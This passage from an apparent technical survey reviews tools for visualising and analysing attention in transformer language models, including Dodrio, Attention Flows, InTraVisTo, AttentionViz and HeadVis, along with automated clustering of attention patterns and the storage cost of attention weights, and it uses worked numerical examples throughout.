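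Neither experiment included the two-column layout of BertViz and exBERT. *Comparative Evaluation of Bipartite, Node-Link, and Matrix-Based Network Representations* (Abdelaal, Schiele and colleagues, 2022) included it in a study of 150 participants, each of whom saw only one layout. The table gives the share of correct answers.

| Task | Matrix | Two columns | Node-link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise the type of network | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.54 |
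| Count the clusters | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| Tell which network has more connections | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Tell whether a node has more incoming or outgoing links | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.72 |

The first task is the most similar to picking out a kind of head in BertViz's model view, and two columns work nearly as well as a matrix for it. Two columns do worst when readers have to judge the number of connections. Abdelaal and colleagues suspect this is partly because transparent lines in a dense network blend into a lighter, smoother surface, which can mislead untrained readers.

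These results apply only partly to attention viewers. The pictures were static, whereas attention viewers let users point at a token. Software had also reordered the nodes to put similarly connected ones next to each other. An attention viewer has to keep the words in reading order, or the diagonal pattern of the previous-token head would disappear.

### Dodrio's circles and arcs

Dodrio combines several layouts with a grammatical analysis of the sentence. Wang and colleagues compute three scores for each head, which set the colour and size of its circle in the overview:

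semantic score m = cosine similarity between the attention each token receives and each token's sentiment score

syntactic score n = head's accuracy on the grammatical relation it predicts best

importance c = head's largest attention weight in a text, averaged over all texts

If a dataset has no sentiment scores, Dodrio uses saliency, an estimate of how much each token contributes to the model's prediction. For the syntactic score, it treats the token that a word attends to most as the attention head's prediction, as Clark and colleagues did.

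Each circle's hue represents m − n, from blue at −1 through purple at 0 to red at 1. The larger of m and n determines how dark the circle is, and c determines its size. A dark blue circle is a head that seems to follow grammar, and a dark red one is a head whose attention matches the sentiment of the words. A purple circle can mean that both scores are high, if it is dark, or that both are low, if it is light.

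All three scores can be high for uninteresting reasons. In a ten-token review where one word has a sentiment score of 1 and the other nine have 0, a head that spreads its attention evenly still gets a semantic score of 1/√10, or about 0.32. The syntactic score doesn't correct for position, so a purely positional head could score 0.70, as Clark and colleagues' fixed-distance baseline does for nouns that modify a following noun, and get a blue circle.

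The importance score is the weakest of the three. It gives a large circle to a head that puts 0.99 of its attention on [SEP], though such a head may contribute little. In GPT-2 the score would be useless, because the first token's attention weight on itself is always 1, so every head would score exactly 1.

The result was similar for DistilBERT, where all the circles were the same size. Wang and colleagues conclude that all of its heads are important, but the scores show only that each head concentrates strongly on some token in nearly every text. They also found that the circles in DistilBERT's later layers were paler than in BERT, and suggested that these heads had learned something other than simple grammar or word meaning. They rightly present this as a hypothesis to test quantitatively.

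Clicking a circle opens the head's attention as a graph, with a choice of three layouts. The grid layout keeps the words in reading order, the radial layout is compact, and the force layout lets users drag words apart. Darker words are more salient, and a slider hides weak connections.

A separate comparison view sets attention against grammar:

1. At the top, right-angled arcs show the sentence's grammatical relations, taken from human annotations or from a parser.
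2. Each selected head gets its own row of words below, with curved arcs above them whose opacity represents the attention weight.
3. Under the words, right-angled arcs show the relations that the head predicts.

The lower arcs are easy to check against the parser's, but they don't show the attention weights. A word with weights of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33 on three others gets the same single arc as a word with a weight of 0.98 on one other. Users need the curved arcs to tell these cases apart.

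The main example in Wang and colleagues' paper on Dodrio is a film review that mentions a "film", then a "genre", then calls the film "it". In head 7 of layer 1, "it" attends strongly to "film". The head can't simply be picking the nearest noun, because that is "genre". But the example doesn't show that the head uses sentiment, as Wang and colleagues propose, because "film" is also the topic of the whole phrase. A review that praised the genre and criticized the film would help distinguish these two explanations. Wang and colleagues planned a user study of Dodrio, but the paper doesn't include one.

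### Paths through the layers

Matrices and two-column plots make it hard to trace the path of information through several layers, because the reader has to find a word on one side and then look it up again on the other. Two tools draw the layers in sequence instead.

DeRose, Wang and Berger (2020), in *Attention Flows*, designed theirs for BERT models that classify sentences. Such models base their decision on the final vector of [CLS], so the plot has [CLS] at its centre. The procedure works outwards:

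1. Find every token to which [CLS] gives more than a threshold weight in at least one head of the last layer. These tokens form the first ring.
2. Find every token to which a token in the first ring gives more than the threshold in the layer before. These form the second ring.
3. Repeat this for all the layers.

The design uses space well because the outer rings have more room and usually hold more tokens. A smaller plot beside it shows each token's position in the original text. Users can also limit the search to selected heads.

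A rating of up to five dots above each word sums up its influence. For every layer, DeRose and colleagues count the heads that link the word to the tokens already selected. They then average the counts, halving the weight with each step away from the last layer:

influence = (count in last layer + ½ × count one layer earlier + ¼ × count two layers earlier + …) / number of layers included

A word with counts of 4 and 6 in the last two layers scores (4 + 3) / 2 = 3.5 over those layers, which the tool rounds up to four dots. Any weight above the threshold counts the same, so with a threshold of 0.40, ten heads at 0.41 outrank four at 0.95.

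Brunello, Rigamonti and colleagues (2025), in *InTraVisTo*, use a Sankey diagram, in which the width of each band represents the size of a flow. It also starts from the model's final vectors and works backwards, but it divides the flow by the lengths of the vectors that a layer adds together:

attention's share = length of attention output / (length of attention output + length of incoming vector)

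Suppose a token has a flow of 1.00, attention's share is 0.30, and the heads' mean weights are 0.60 for "Italy" and 0.40 for the token itself. "Italy" then gets 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.18, and the remaining 0.82 stays with the token. The feed-forward network, the layers' other processing step, gets a band based on the same kind of ratio.

| | Attention Flows | InTraVisTo |
|---|---|---|
| Arrangement of layers | Rings around [CLS] | Rows from bottom to top |
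| Heads | Any head above a threshold | Mean of all heads |
| Vector a token already had | Left out | Included |
| Strength of connections | Number of heads | Width of bands |

The differences matter most for a specialised head. In the earlier layer, only one of 12 heads attended to the verb's object, with a weight of 0.96. With a threshold of 0.5, Attention Flows includes the object. InTraVisTo starts from the mean across heads, 0.085, and multiplying that by a share of 0.30 gives less than 0.03. Its option to display only the largest attention contributions could then remove the band.

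Attention Flows has a different limitation because it leaves out the residual connection. If [CLS] received information from a word in layer 8 and then just kept it, that word can be missing from the rings. InTraVisTo would show the kept information as a wide band running straight up.

DeRose and colleagues use colour to compare BERT before and after training on a task. When two sentences were not paraphrases, the trained model attended to the words that distinguished them, while the original model tended to attend to words they shared. Three language researchers and seven crowdworkers tried the tool. All seven crowdworkers found that the trained model focused better on relevant details, but their comments show that they knew which model was which. One researcher found the central plot rather complex.

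The example diagram in the InTraVisTo paper shows only the top five layers, because a diagram of all 32 would be very tall. The paper's main case is a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model that was asked to reverse 13843234 and produced 43234381, swapping an 8 and a 3. A companion heatmap, which translates internal vectors into the tokens they most resemble, showed an 8 in the output of one late feed-forward step. In the flow diagram, that step accounted for 1.7 percent of the flow, compared with at least 1.8 percent for other parts of the layer.

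That difference is too small to explain much. The tool's other function was more informative. When Brunello and colleagues inserted the vector for 8 at an earlier point, the model wrote the two digits in the right order but then added an extra 3 at the end.

### When a word has several pieces

Grammatical analysis works with words, while attention works with tokens. Anyone who compares the two therefore needs a rule for words that the tokenizer has split. Clark and colleagues add up the attention *to* the pieces of a word and average the attention *from* them:

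weight from word A to word B = sum of all weights from A's pieces to B's pieces / number of pieces in A

With this rule, the weights from each word still sum to 1. Averaging in both directions would break this. Consider "good interpretability matters", with the long word split into "interpret" and "ability" and these weights from "matters":

| Attended word | Weights of its pieces | Sum | Mean | Mean, rescaled to sum to 1 |
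|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| interpretability | 0.30 and 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| matters | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.13 |

If the viewer sums the attention weights on each word's pieces, "matters" attends most to "interpretability", its grammatical subject, but if it averages them, "matters" attends most to "good". In a display that draws only the strongest arc from each word, the head would therefore appear to find the subject with summing and miss it with averaging.

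The sum is the better measure of how much attention the whole word gets, because each piece passes on its own value vector. But summing favors words that are split into more pieces. A head that spread its attention evenly over these four tokens would also give "interpretability" 0.50, but would give "Good" only 0.25 rather than 0.40. In a 20-token text, such a head would give a five-piece name 0.25 and an unsplit word 0.05. Tokenizers mostly split rare words, so summing can make a head appear to favor names and technical terms.

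Averaging the attention from a split word's pieces can also hide how they differ and how they attend to each other. Suppose "interpret" gives "good" 0.80 and itself 0.20, while "ability" gives "good" 0.05, "interpret" 0.90 and itself 0.05. The merged word gives "good" 0.425 and itself 0.575, which describes neither piece. The strong link from "ability" back to "interpret", the kind that Luger and colleagues found in Claude Haiku 3.5, now looks like a word's ordinary attention to itself.

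In a model with a causal mask, only the last piece of a split word can attend to the whole word. If "Interpretability" is split into "Interpret" and "ability", "Interpret" can't attend to "ability". Averaging their attention therefore mixes a pattern computed from the whole word with one computed from only part of it. A viewer avoids this by default if it keeps the tokens separate and merges them only on request.

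### How people read coloured words

Readers may misinterpret shaded text even when the numbers behind it are correct. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 crowdworkers 150 short review sentences each, with the words shaded in different intensities of red. The participants rated from 1 to 7 how important a given word had been to a model that judged sentiment. The study tested saliency scores, not attention weights. Because the scores in this first experiment were random, any systematic effect of the words themselves on the ratings had to come from the readers.

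Colour had by far the largest effect, as it should. But ratings also rose with word length up to about eight characters, then fell. Schuff and colleagues attribute the rise to the larger coloured area behind a longer word. Words in longer sentences got lower ratings, and strongly positive or negative words got higher ones. One participant gave a clearly red full stop only a 3, not seeing why it should matter. Readers who discount punctuation this way may misread BERT's attention, because much of it goes to punctuation.

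The word-length effect appeared again with 25 German speakers and a fact-checking task, and with 60 further participants who saw scores from integrated gradients, a method that estimates each word's influence on a prediction. The effects of sentence length and sentiment were less consistent across the experiments. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) reproduced the word-length effect on longer Wikipedia texts, with both random scores and another saliency method.

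Shaded attention weights are probably affected too, since readers see the same kind of picture. Experienced analysts may do better than crowdworkers, but none of these experiments tested them. In running text, word length could also add to the effect of summing word pieces, because a split word tends to have both a higher total and a larger coloured area.

Layout can remove this bias. When Schuff and colleagues drew the scores as bars separately from the text, word length no longer affected the ratings, though most of the other influences remained. A matrix has the same advantage, since its cells are the same size for "a" and "interpretability". The boxes in Jones's script do too, since they all have the same width.

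## From one sentence to a whole dataset, 2021 to 2026

BertViz and Dodrio draw one text at a time. To learn what a head usually does, an analyst has to load sentence after sentence and remember the earlier plots. exBERT could also search a corpus, but each search started from a single token in the text on the screen. Newer tools run a head on hundreds or thousands of texts and show the results together.

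### From a plot to a score

Anthropic's *PySvelte*, from 2021, let researchers build interactive web graphics and call them from Python, which most of them use. Its example component displayed attention patterns. Anthropic archived the library in December 2021, and Alan Cooney and Neel Nanda built on it in *CircuitsVis* (2022), which works in notebooks and on web pages. CircuitsVis draws a small matrix for each head, and users can click a head or token to keep it selected.

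Both tools draw a single text. A tutorial for TransformerLens, a library for examining the inside of language models, adds a simple survey. It looks for induction heads, which help a model continue repeated sequences. If "Michael" was followed by "Jordan" earlier in a text, an induction head attends from a later "Michael" back to "Jordan". The *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook* finds such heads in GPT-2 as follows:

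1. Draw 50 random tokens and write them twice in a row. Do this for ten sequences.
2. For each head, average the attention weights that tokens give to the token 49 places back. The second copy of a token comes 50 places after the first, so the token that followed the first copy is 49 places back.
3. Show the 144 averages as a grid of colours.

Because the tokens are random, a head can't score well by following grammar. Head 5 in layer 5 gets an extremely high score, and the notebook then plots its attention pattern on a shorter repeated sequence, where the expected diagonal stripe appears. The plot is now used to check a head already picked out by a measurement, whereas Vig had to pick his heads by eye in 2019.

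The drawback is that a score detects only the behaviour it was designed to detect. It is also weak evidence of behaviour on ordinary text, where a sequence of 50 random tokens never occurs twice in a row.

### AttentionViz: one map for many texts

*AttentionViz* (Yeh, Chen and colleagues, 2023) plots the query and key vectors of each attention head, without defining a behaviour in advance. Each head has one scatter plot of the vectors from all tokens in 200 sentences, about 10,000 vectors of 64 numbers each, with queries as green points and keys as pink points. A grid shows the plots of all 144 heads in BERT or GPT-2, much like BertViz's model view but with points instead of lines.

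The map is meant to place each query close to the keys it matches. This would follow if all vectors had the same length, because the dot product would then depend only on the angle between them. But real vectors differ in length, and in some heads the queries and keys form two separate clouds. Yeh and colleagues therefore make two adjustments that leave every attention weight unchanged.

The first adds the same vector to every key, so that queries and keys have the same average. In the "the cat sat" example, the three queries average (0.67, 1, 0.67, 0.33) and the three keys average (0.67, 0.67, 0.67, 0). Adding (0, 0.33, 0, 0.33) to each key makes the averages equal. For the query of "sat", the dot products all rise by the same amount, from 0, 4 and 2 to 0.67, 4.67 and 2.67, so softmax returns the same weights.

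The second adjustment multiplies all queries by a number c and divides all keys by c, which leaves their dot products unchanged. Yeh and colleagues choose the c for which distance tracks the dot product best, giving nearby pairs more weight. They added this step because of GPT-2, whose queries were on average 4.59 shorter than its keys. In BERT, the average difference was only 0.41. None of the experts they interviewed could explain the gap.

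After these steps, the average rank correlation between cosine distance and dot product was −0.938 for BERT and −0.792 for GPT-2, where −1 would mean that a closer key always has a higher dot product with the query. Distance therefore predicts the dot product well in BERT and less well in GPT-2. The two measures can disagree because cosine distance depends only on the angle between two vectors, while the dot product also depends on their lengths. For example, the query (2, 0) points in the same direction as the key (1.5, 0), but its dot product with that key is 3, compared with 12 for the longer key (6, 3).

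Even a perfect correlation would not make distance equivalent to attention. A query from one sentence can lie right next to a key from another, although the model never computes attention between the two tokens. In GPT-2, the nearest key may belong to a later token, which the mask hides. A key close to a query can still get a small weight if many other keys in the sentence are just as close.

The map has the same problem as the neuron view. It can look different for two versions of a model that have identical attention weights but different queries and keys. Choosing c fixes only one of the many numbers that can vary without changing the attention weights.

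AttentionViz offers PCA, t-SNE and UMAP for reducing 64 dimensions to two or three. PCA keeps the directions in which the points vary most. t-SNE and UMAP are designed to keep neighbours together and may distort larger distances. One of the experts liked the striking shapes but asked, "How do I know if I can trust what I see?"

Yeh and colleagues deal with this by going back to individual sentences. Several heads in BERT's layer 3 form spirals. In head 9, colouring the points by position shows that later tokens lie further inside the spiral, and a BertViz-style plot confirms that the head attends to the next token. Heads whose points form small clumps follow position even more strictly. Where queries and keys overlap heavily, tokens tend to attend to themselves or to other copies of the same word. The shapes work like the thumbnails in BertViz's model view, but each summarises 200 sentences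 rather than one.

The choice of texts still matters. Most shapes stayed the same across datasets, but some later BERT heads formed layered bands only on an entailment dataset, in which the model compares two sentences. A user who loaded only Wikipedia sentences would not have seen these bands.

AttentionViz leaves out the value vectors, so it doesn't show what a head passes on. When users add attention lines to the map, the tool draws only the two strongest for each token, so a third target is hidden even if its weight is nearly the same.

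### How HeadVis surveys a head

HeadVis returns to attention weights and running text, but organises them by head. A script runs the model over a dataset and saves the results, which a web page then displays. The analysis then takes three steps.

The user starts with a scatter plot in which each point is a head. The axes and colour can show the layer or measurements such as the induction score, attention to the previous token, or entropy, which is high when a head spreads its attention widely. Luger and colleagues recommend starting with heads at the extremes. They compute the induction score from ordinary text rather than repeated random tokens, but count only exact repetitions. Heads in the middle layers often match more loosely, so the score doesn't capture their behaviour.

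Neuronpedia's Head Finder does the same job with a list of heads ranked by a chosen measurement. Lin and Chanin use it to find an induction head in Qwen3.5-0.8B that follows a repeated species name, "Glenea anticepunctata". When a user points at a token, orange lines connect it to the earlier tokens it attends to, and grey lines connect it to the later tokens that attend to it.

Clicking on a head opens its example texts. HeadVis sorts them into ten groups by the strongest attention weight in each text and shows samples from every group. This improves on showing only the strongest examples, which Bolukbasi and colleagues found misleading for BERT's neurons. If a head's top group contains only dates and its middle groups contain names and lists, the user can see that "date head" is too narrow a label.

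Luger and colleagues specify that the strongest weight should be found after leaving out the first row and first column of the attention pattern. Including the first row would give every head a maximum of 1 on every text, the same flaw that would make Dodrio's importance score useless for GPT-2. Leaving out the first column excludes null attention to the first token. It doesn't exclude attention sinks elsewhere in the text, and if the text starts with an ordinary word, it also removes any meaningful attention to that word.

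Finally, the user can select a pair of tokens to see why the head connects them. HeadVis lists feature pairs and their contributions to the attention score, calculated with Kamath and colleagues' method. It also splits the head's output into features to show what the head passes on after attending to a token.

One head that Luger and colleagues examined works like an induction head that matches rhymes instead of tokens. In a poem, it attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". This can't be ordinary induction, because "gleam" doesn't occur earlier. The main query feature responds to an "-ea" sound at the end of a line, and the main key feature responds to a line break after an "ee" sound. The head's output simply copies the line break.

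### What the maximum hides

HeadVis colours each token by the largest weight it gives to any other token, and pressing a key switches to the largest weight it receives. With a causal mask and the first column left out, these rows get the following shades (any remaining attention goes to the first token):

| Attention weights from one token | Shade |
|---|---|
| 0.90 on one token | 0.90 |
| 0.30 on each of three tokens | 0.30 |
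| 0.30 on one token, 0.01 on each of 70 others | 0.30 |
| 0.05 on one token | 0.05 |
| 0.05 on each of 20 tokens | 0.05 |

The second and third rows look the same, although one token has three clear targets and the other has one target and a lot of scattered attention. The last two rows also look the same, even though one is almost entirely null attention and the other spreads all its attention over 20 places in the text. The heads that count hidden records in Qwen and Gemma also spread their attention over many places, so they could look idle in HeadVis and end up in the lower groups.

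Pointing at a token reveals its targets, but users are less likely to point at pale tokens. Entropy in the scatter plot can help because it separates focused heads from diffuse ones, but it doesn't show whether the diffuse attention falls on anything relevant.

Luger and colleagues point out a related gap. So far they have studied one pair of tokens at a time, which can't reveal a rule such as "attend to A if it is present, otherwise to B." A head could implement this rule by giving A's key a higher score than B's.

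### Line breaks, years and split words

The head first studied for line width also links the pieces of split years and split words. To check whether it handles these cases differently, Luger and colleagues took the token pairs for which it had the largest output and applied PCA to the queries, keys and outputs. Years, split words and line breaks formed separate clusters in all three sets of vectors.

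They are fairly confident that this one head has several unrelated functions. Most of the examples they looked at fitted one of the three. They point out that PCA can mislead, because the directions in which vectors vary most may not be the ones that affect attention. A stricter test, which nobody has done yet, would be to replace the head with three simpler heads, one for each function, and check whether together they give the same output.

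Browsing also failed to reveal the exact limits of the behaviour. When Luger and colleagues ran 1,000 prompts that differed only in the year, from 1000 to 1999, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986. The examples and the feature attributions had both suggested that it covers all of these years, which the tokenizer splits into a 1 and a three-digit number. A sweep like this makes it easy to find a boundary that a sample of real texts might never show.

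Another head, known for picking the answer to multiple-choice questions, was harder to interpret. None of its strongest examples were multiple-choice questions, and PCA showed one continuous cloud. Feature attributions were more consistent. They showed the head finding content that the model had marked as relevant and copying it. In multiple-choice questions that content is the correct answer, and the same description fitted a sentiment task and a dialogue. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the head has a single, broad function, but they have examined only a handful of examples, and "relevant content" is vague enough to fit many texts.

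### The foreign city

The most puzzling head attends between places, people and teams. A list of its top tokens showed this, but the example texts didn't show what determines which of them it connects. In one text, it attended from "Knicks" to the basketball player Kidd but not from "Nets" to Kidd, although he is better known for playing for the Nets.

Luger and colleagues suspected that attention in this head is weaker between things that belong together, and wrote 185 sentences to test this. Each sentence listed five cities as being in one country, although one of them was foreign. In 98 percent of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the other four. Ranking the cities at random would give this result 20 percent of the time.

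After subtracting the averages, a country's query vector has a mean cosine similarity of −0.47 with the keys of its own cities and 0.01 with those of other cities. This suggests that the head lowers the scores of a country's own cities rather than raising the score of the foreign one. The foreign city then gets the most attention because softmax weights must sum to 1. For instance, if four cities have a score of −2 and the fifth has 0, the fifth gets 0.65 of the attention among them and each of the others gets 0.09.

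Luger and colleagues returned to the dataset examples with this explanation, but the examples were still unclear. Some had nothing to do with places. In others, all the places came from the same region, so there was no odd one out. The head's reliable behavior in sentences written to test it is apparently only part of what it does in ordinary text.

One example turned out to be closer to the test sentences than it looked. In a text about a trip to Zambia, "Ivory", from "Ivory Coast", gave a weight of 0.87 to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh". The researchers replaced the country and measured the weight again:

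| Country or city in the text | Weight on "a" |
|---|---|
| Ivory Coast (original) | 0.87 |
| Zambia | 0.08 |
| Lusaka, Zambia's capital | 0.10 |
| 51 other African countries, median | 0.27 |

The feature attributions showed why Zambia made a difference, which the printed word "a" could not explain. The vector at "a" contained a Zambian feature because a head in an earlier layer had attended from "a" to Chikumbuso, a Zambian charity mentioned earlier in the text, and written Zambian features into that vector.

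This is good evidence that the head responds to something not visible in the tokens. It doesn't fully explain the weight of 0.87, since the typical African country got less than a third of that. The direction is also reversed, because the token that doesn't fit is the attending one here but was the attended city in the test sentences. The swaps changed only the query. Replacing "Chikumbuso" with the name of a charity from another country would test the other half of the explanation.

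The public release lacks two functions that Luger and colleagues used in this investigation. One lets users type in their own text. The release describes how this function should work but leaves users to write the code, and suggests asking Claude to do it. The other ranks all heads by their attention between two chosen tokens, which is how the researchers found the earlier head. With only the ready-made pages, users can still find odd examples like this one but will struggle to explain them.

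### Sorting patterns automatically

HeadVis still relies on a person to read the examples. With tens of thousands of heads, it would help if software first grouped those that behave alike.

The project *Motifs in Attention Patterns of Large Language Models* uses measurements chosen by hand:

1. Run several models on varied texts and collect the attention patterns.
2. Compute a set of features for each pattern.
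3. Standardise the features and reduce them with PCA, so that each pattern becomes a point.
4. Measure the distance between heads. Each head has one point per text, so this means comparing clouds of points.
5. Place the heads on a map according to these distances.

Comparing clouds is better than comparing averages. If one head always spreads its attention moderately and another switches between very focused and very diffuse patterns, their averages may be equal but their clouds won't overlap much. The project's web page has interactive maps for finding similar heads, but it gives no numbers on how well the grouping works.

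*Induction Meets Biology* (2026) used such features to sort 102 heads of ESM-C, a protein language model, into three groups. The largest contains 62 heads that attend a fixed number of positions away. Another 28 heads favour certain amino acids, and 12 are induction heads. These groups match what the researchers had seen when they inspected patterns by eye. The match is a little less impressive given that they chose to have three groups partly because they could interpret the results.

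In *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026) used a neural network to learn the features. They treated each attention pattern as a 256-by-256-pixel greyscale image and trained an image model to fill in missing parts. The patterns came from three sizes of StarCoder2, a family of code-writing models, as the models completed Java programs.

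During training, the image model receives half of the picture's patches, each 32 pixels wide, and has to reconstruct the other half. To do this well, it has to learn which shapes are common. Colour scaling mattered as much here as it does for human readers, because with the original weights a few very bright pixels dominated and the reconstructions failed. Katzy and colleagues therefore took logarithms of the weights first. A model trained on one size of StarCoder2 also worked on the others, though its error rose from between 0.0071 and 0.0076 to as much as 0.0101.

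For the survey, Katzy and colleagues ran 10,000 examples of each of 11 tasks, such as completing a number, an operator or the end of a line. The largest StarCoder2 has 1,920 heads, so it produced 211 million patterns. The image model turned each pattern into 512 numbers. Clustering them all together would have taken too much computation, so they clustered each head's 110,000 patterns separately. The result shows how many kinds of pattern a head produces, but not whether a cluster in one head matches a cluster in another.

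Some clusters contained familiar shapes, such as diagonals and vertical stripes. Others contained squares that, as far as Katzy and colleagues know, nobody had described before. These squares disappeared when the input was random tokens, which the researchers take as a possible sign of meaningful computation. But random tokens also lack the brackets, repeated names and line breaks of a Java file, so the squares may just follow the layout of the code. The method compares whole pictures, so it put squares of different sizes into different clusters.

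Katzy and colleagues then tested whether a classifier could use the cluster that each head's pattern fell into to predict whether StarCoder2's next token was correct. Half of the examples were correct, so guessing would score 50 percent. The classifier reached 55 to 60 percent for names, true-or-false values and text strings, and just over 70 percent for line ends in the largest model. The shapes of attention patterns therefore carry some information about errors, but not much for most tasks.

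Finally, they switched off the heads that mattered most to the classifier. On 1,000 correct and 1,000 incorrect predictions of line ends, the largest model had a net gain of up to 271 correct answers, or 13.6 percent of the 2,000 cases. For text strings, the best net gain in any model was 112. Switching off too many heads, often a few hundred, made every prediction wrong.

The 13.6 percent gain depends on the even split between correct and incorrect cases. Suppose the change repairs 300 of the 1,000 errors and spoils 29 of the 1,000 correct answers, for the same net gain of 271. A model that is right 90 percent of the time makes 100 errors in 1,000 predictions. At the same rates, the change would repair 30 of those errors and spoil 26 of the 900 correct answers, a gain of about 0.4 percent.

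It is also odd that removing heads helped whether their patterns pointed to correct answers or to errors. Katzy and colleagues suggest that parts of the model compete and that removing some of them resolves the competition, but they say this needs more research. They recommend the method for choosing which heads to study in detail, a more modest use that doesn't depend on this explanation.

### The cost of keeping the weights

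Katzy and colleagues cut every text to 256 tokens, and AttentionViz used single sentences. Longer texts quickly become impractical to store. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 1,024 patterns per text. At two bytes per weight, a text of 100 tokens takes 20 megabytes. A text of 10,000 tokens takes

1,024 × 10,000 × 10,000 × 2 bytes = 205 gigabytes

A causal mask makes half of these weights zero, but the rest still take up 102 gigabytes for one text. A survey of 1,000 short texts, each 100 tokens long, needs 20 gigabytes.

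Often the weights never exist in one place. *FlashAttention* (2022) introduced a way to compute attention block by block in a chip's small, fast memory. For each attending token, the program keeps only the output so far, the highest score so far (m) and a running sum (ℓ) of e^(score − m). In the "the cat sat" example, "sat" has scores of 0, 2 and 1. If the first block contains "the" and "cat", then m is 2 and ℓ is 1.135. The second block, "sat", raises ℓ to 1.503. If a later block had a score above 2, the program would update m and rescale the earlier results.

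FlashAttention produces the same output as ordinary attention, but it discards each block's weights as soon as it has used them. According to *GatedFWA* (2025), it is now the default in software for large language models, and Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* lists several versions of it. A viewer that needs the weights has to use slower code that builds the full table, or recompute them from the queries and keys.

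Recomputing a single weight is cheap if the program has kept m and ℓ:

attention weight = e^(score − m) / ℓ

For "cat", this is e⁰ / 1.503, or 0.67 as before. A tool could therefore store the queries and keys and work out weights only when a user points at a token. The table compares the options for one text of 10,000 tokens, assuming that each query and key has 128 numbers and that every head has its own keys:

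| What the tool stores | Size |
|---|---|
| All weights | 205 GB |
| All weights except those the mask sets to zero | 102 GB |
| Queries and keys | 5.2 GB |
| The 20 largest weights in each row, with their positions | 1.2 GB |

HeadVis takes the last approach. For each attending token, it stores either a fixed number of the largest weights or all weights above a threshold. Its files are plain text, so they are larger than you would expect from the table, but a web page can display them without running the model.

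Keeping the largest weights in each row preserves the default colours exactly, unless only one weight is kept and it belongs to the first token. The other colouring, by the largest weight a token receives, is less reliable, because a token outside every row's top 20 appears to receive no attention, even if thousands of later tokens each give it a little. When a head spreads its attention evenly over 10,000 tokens, the 20 stored weights add up to 0.2 percent of the total. Measurements such as entropy need the full row, so the script has to compute them before it discards the smaller weights.
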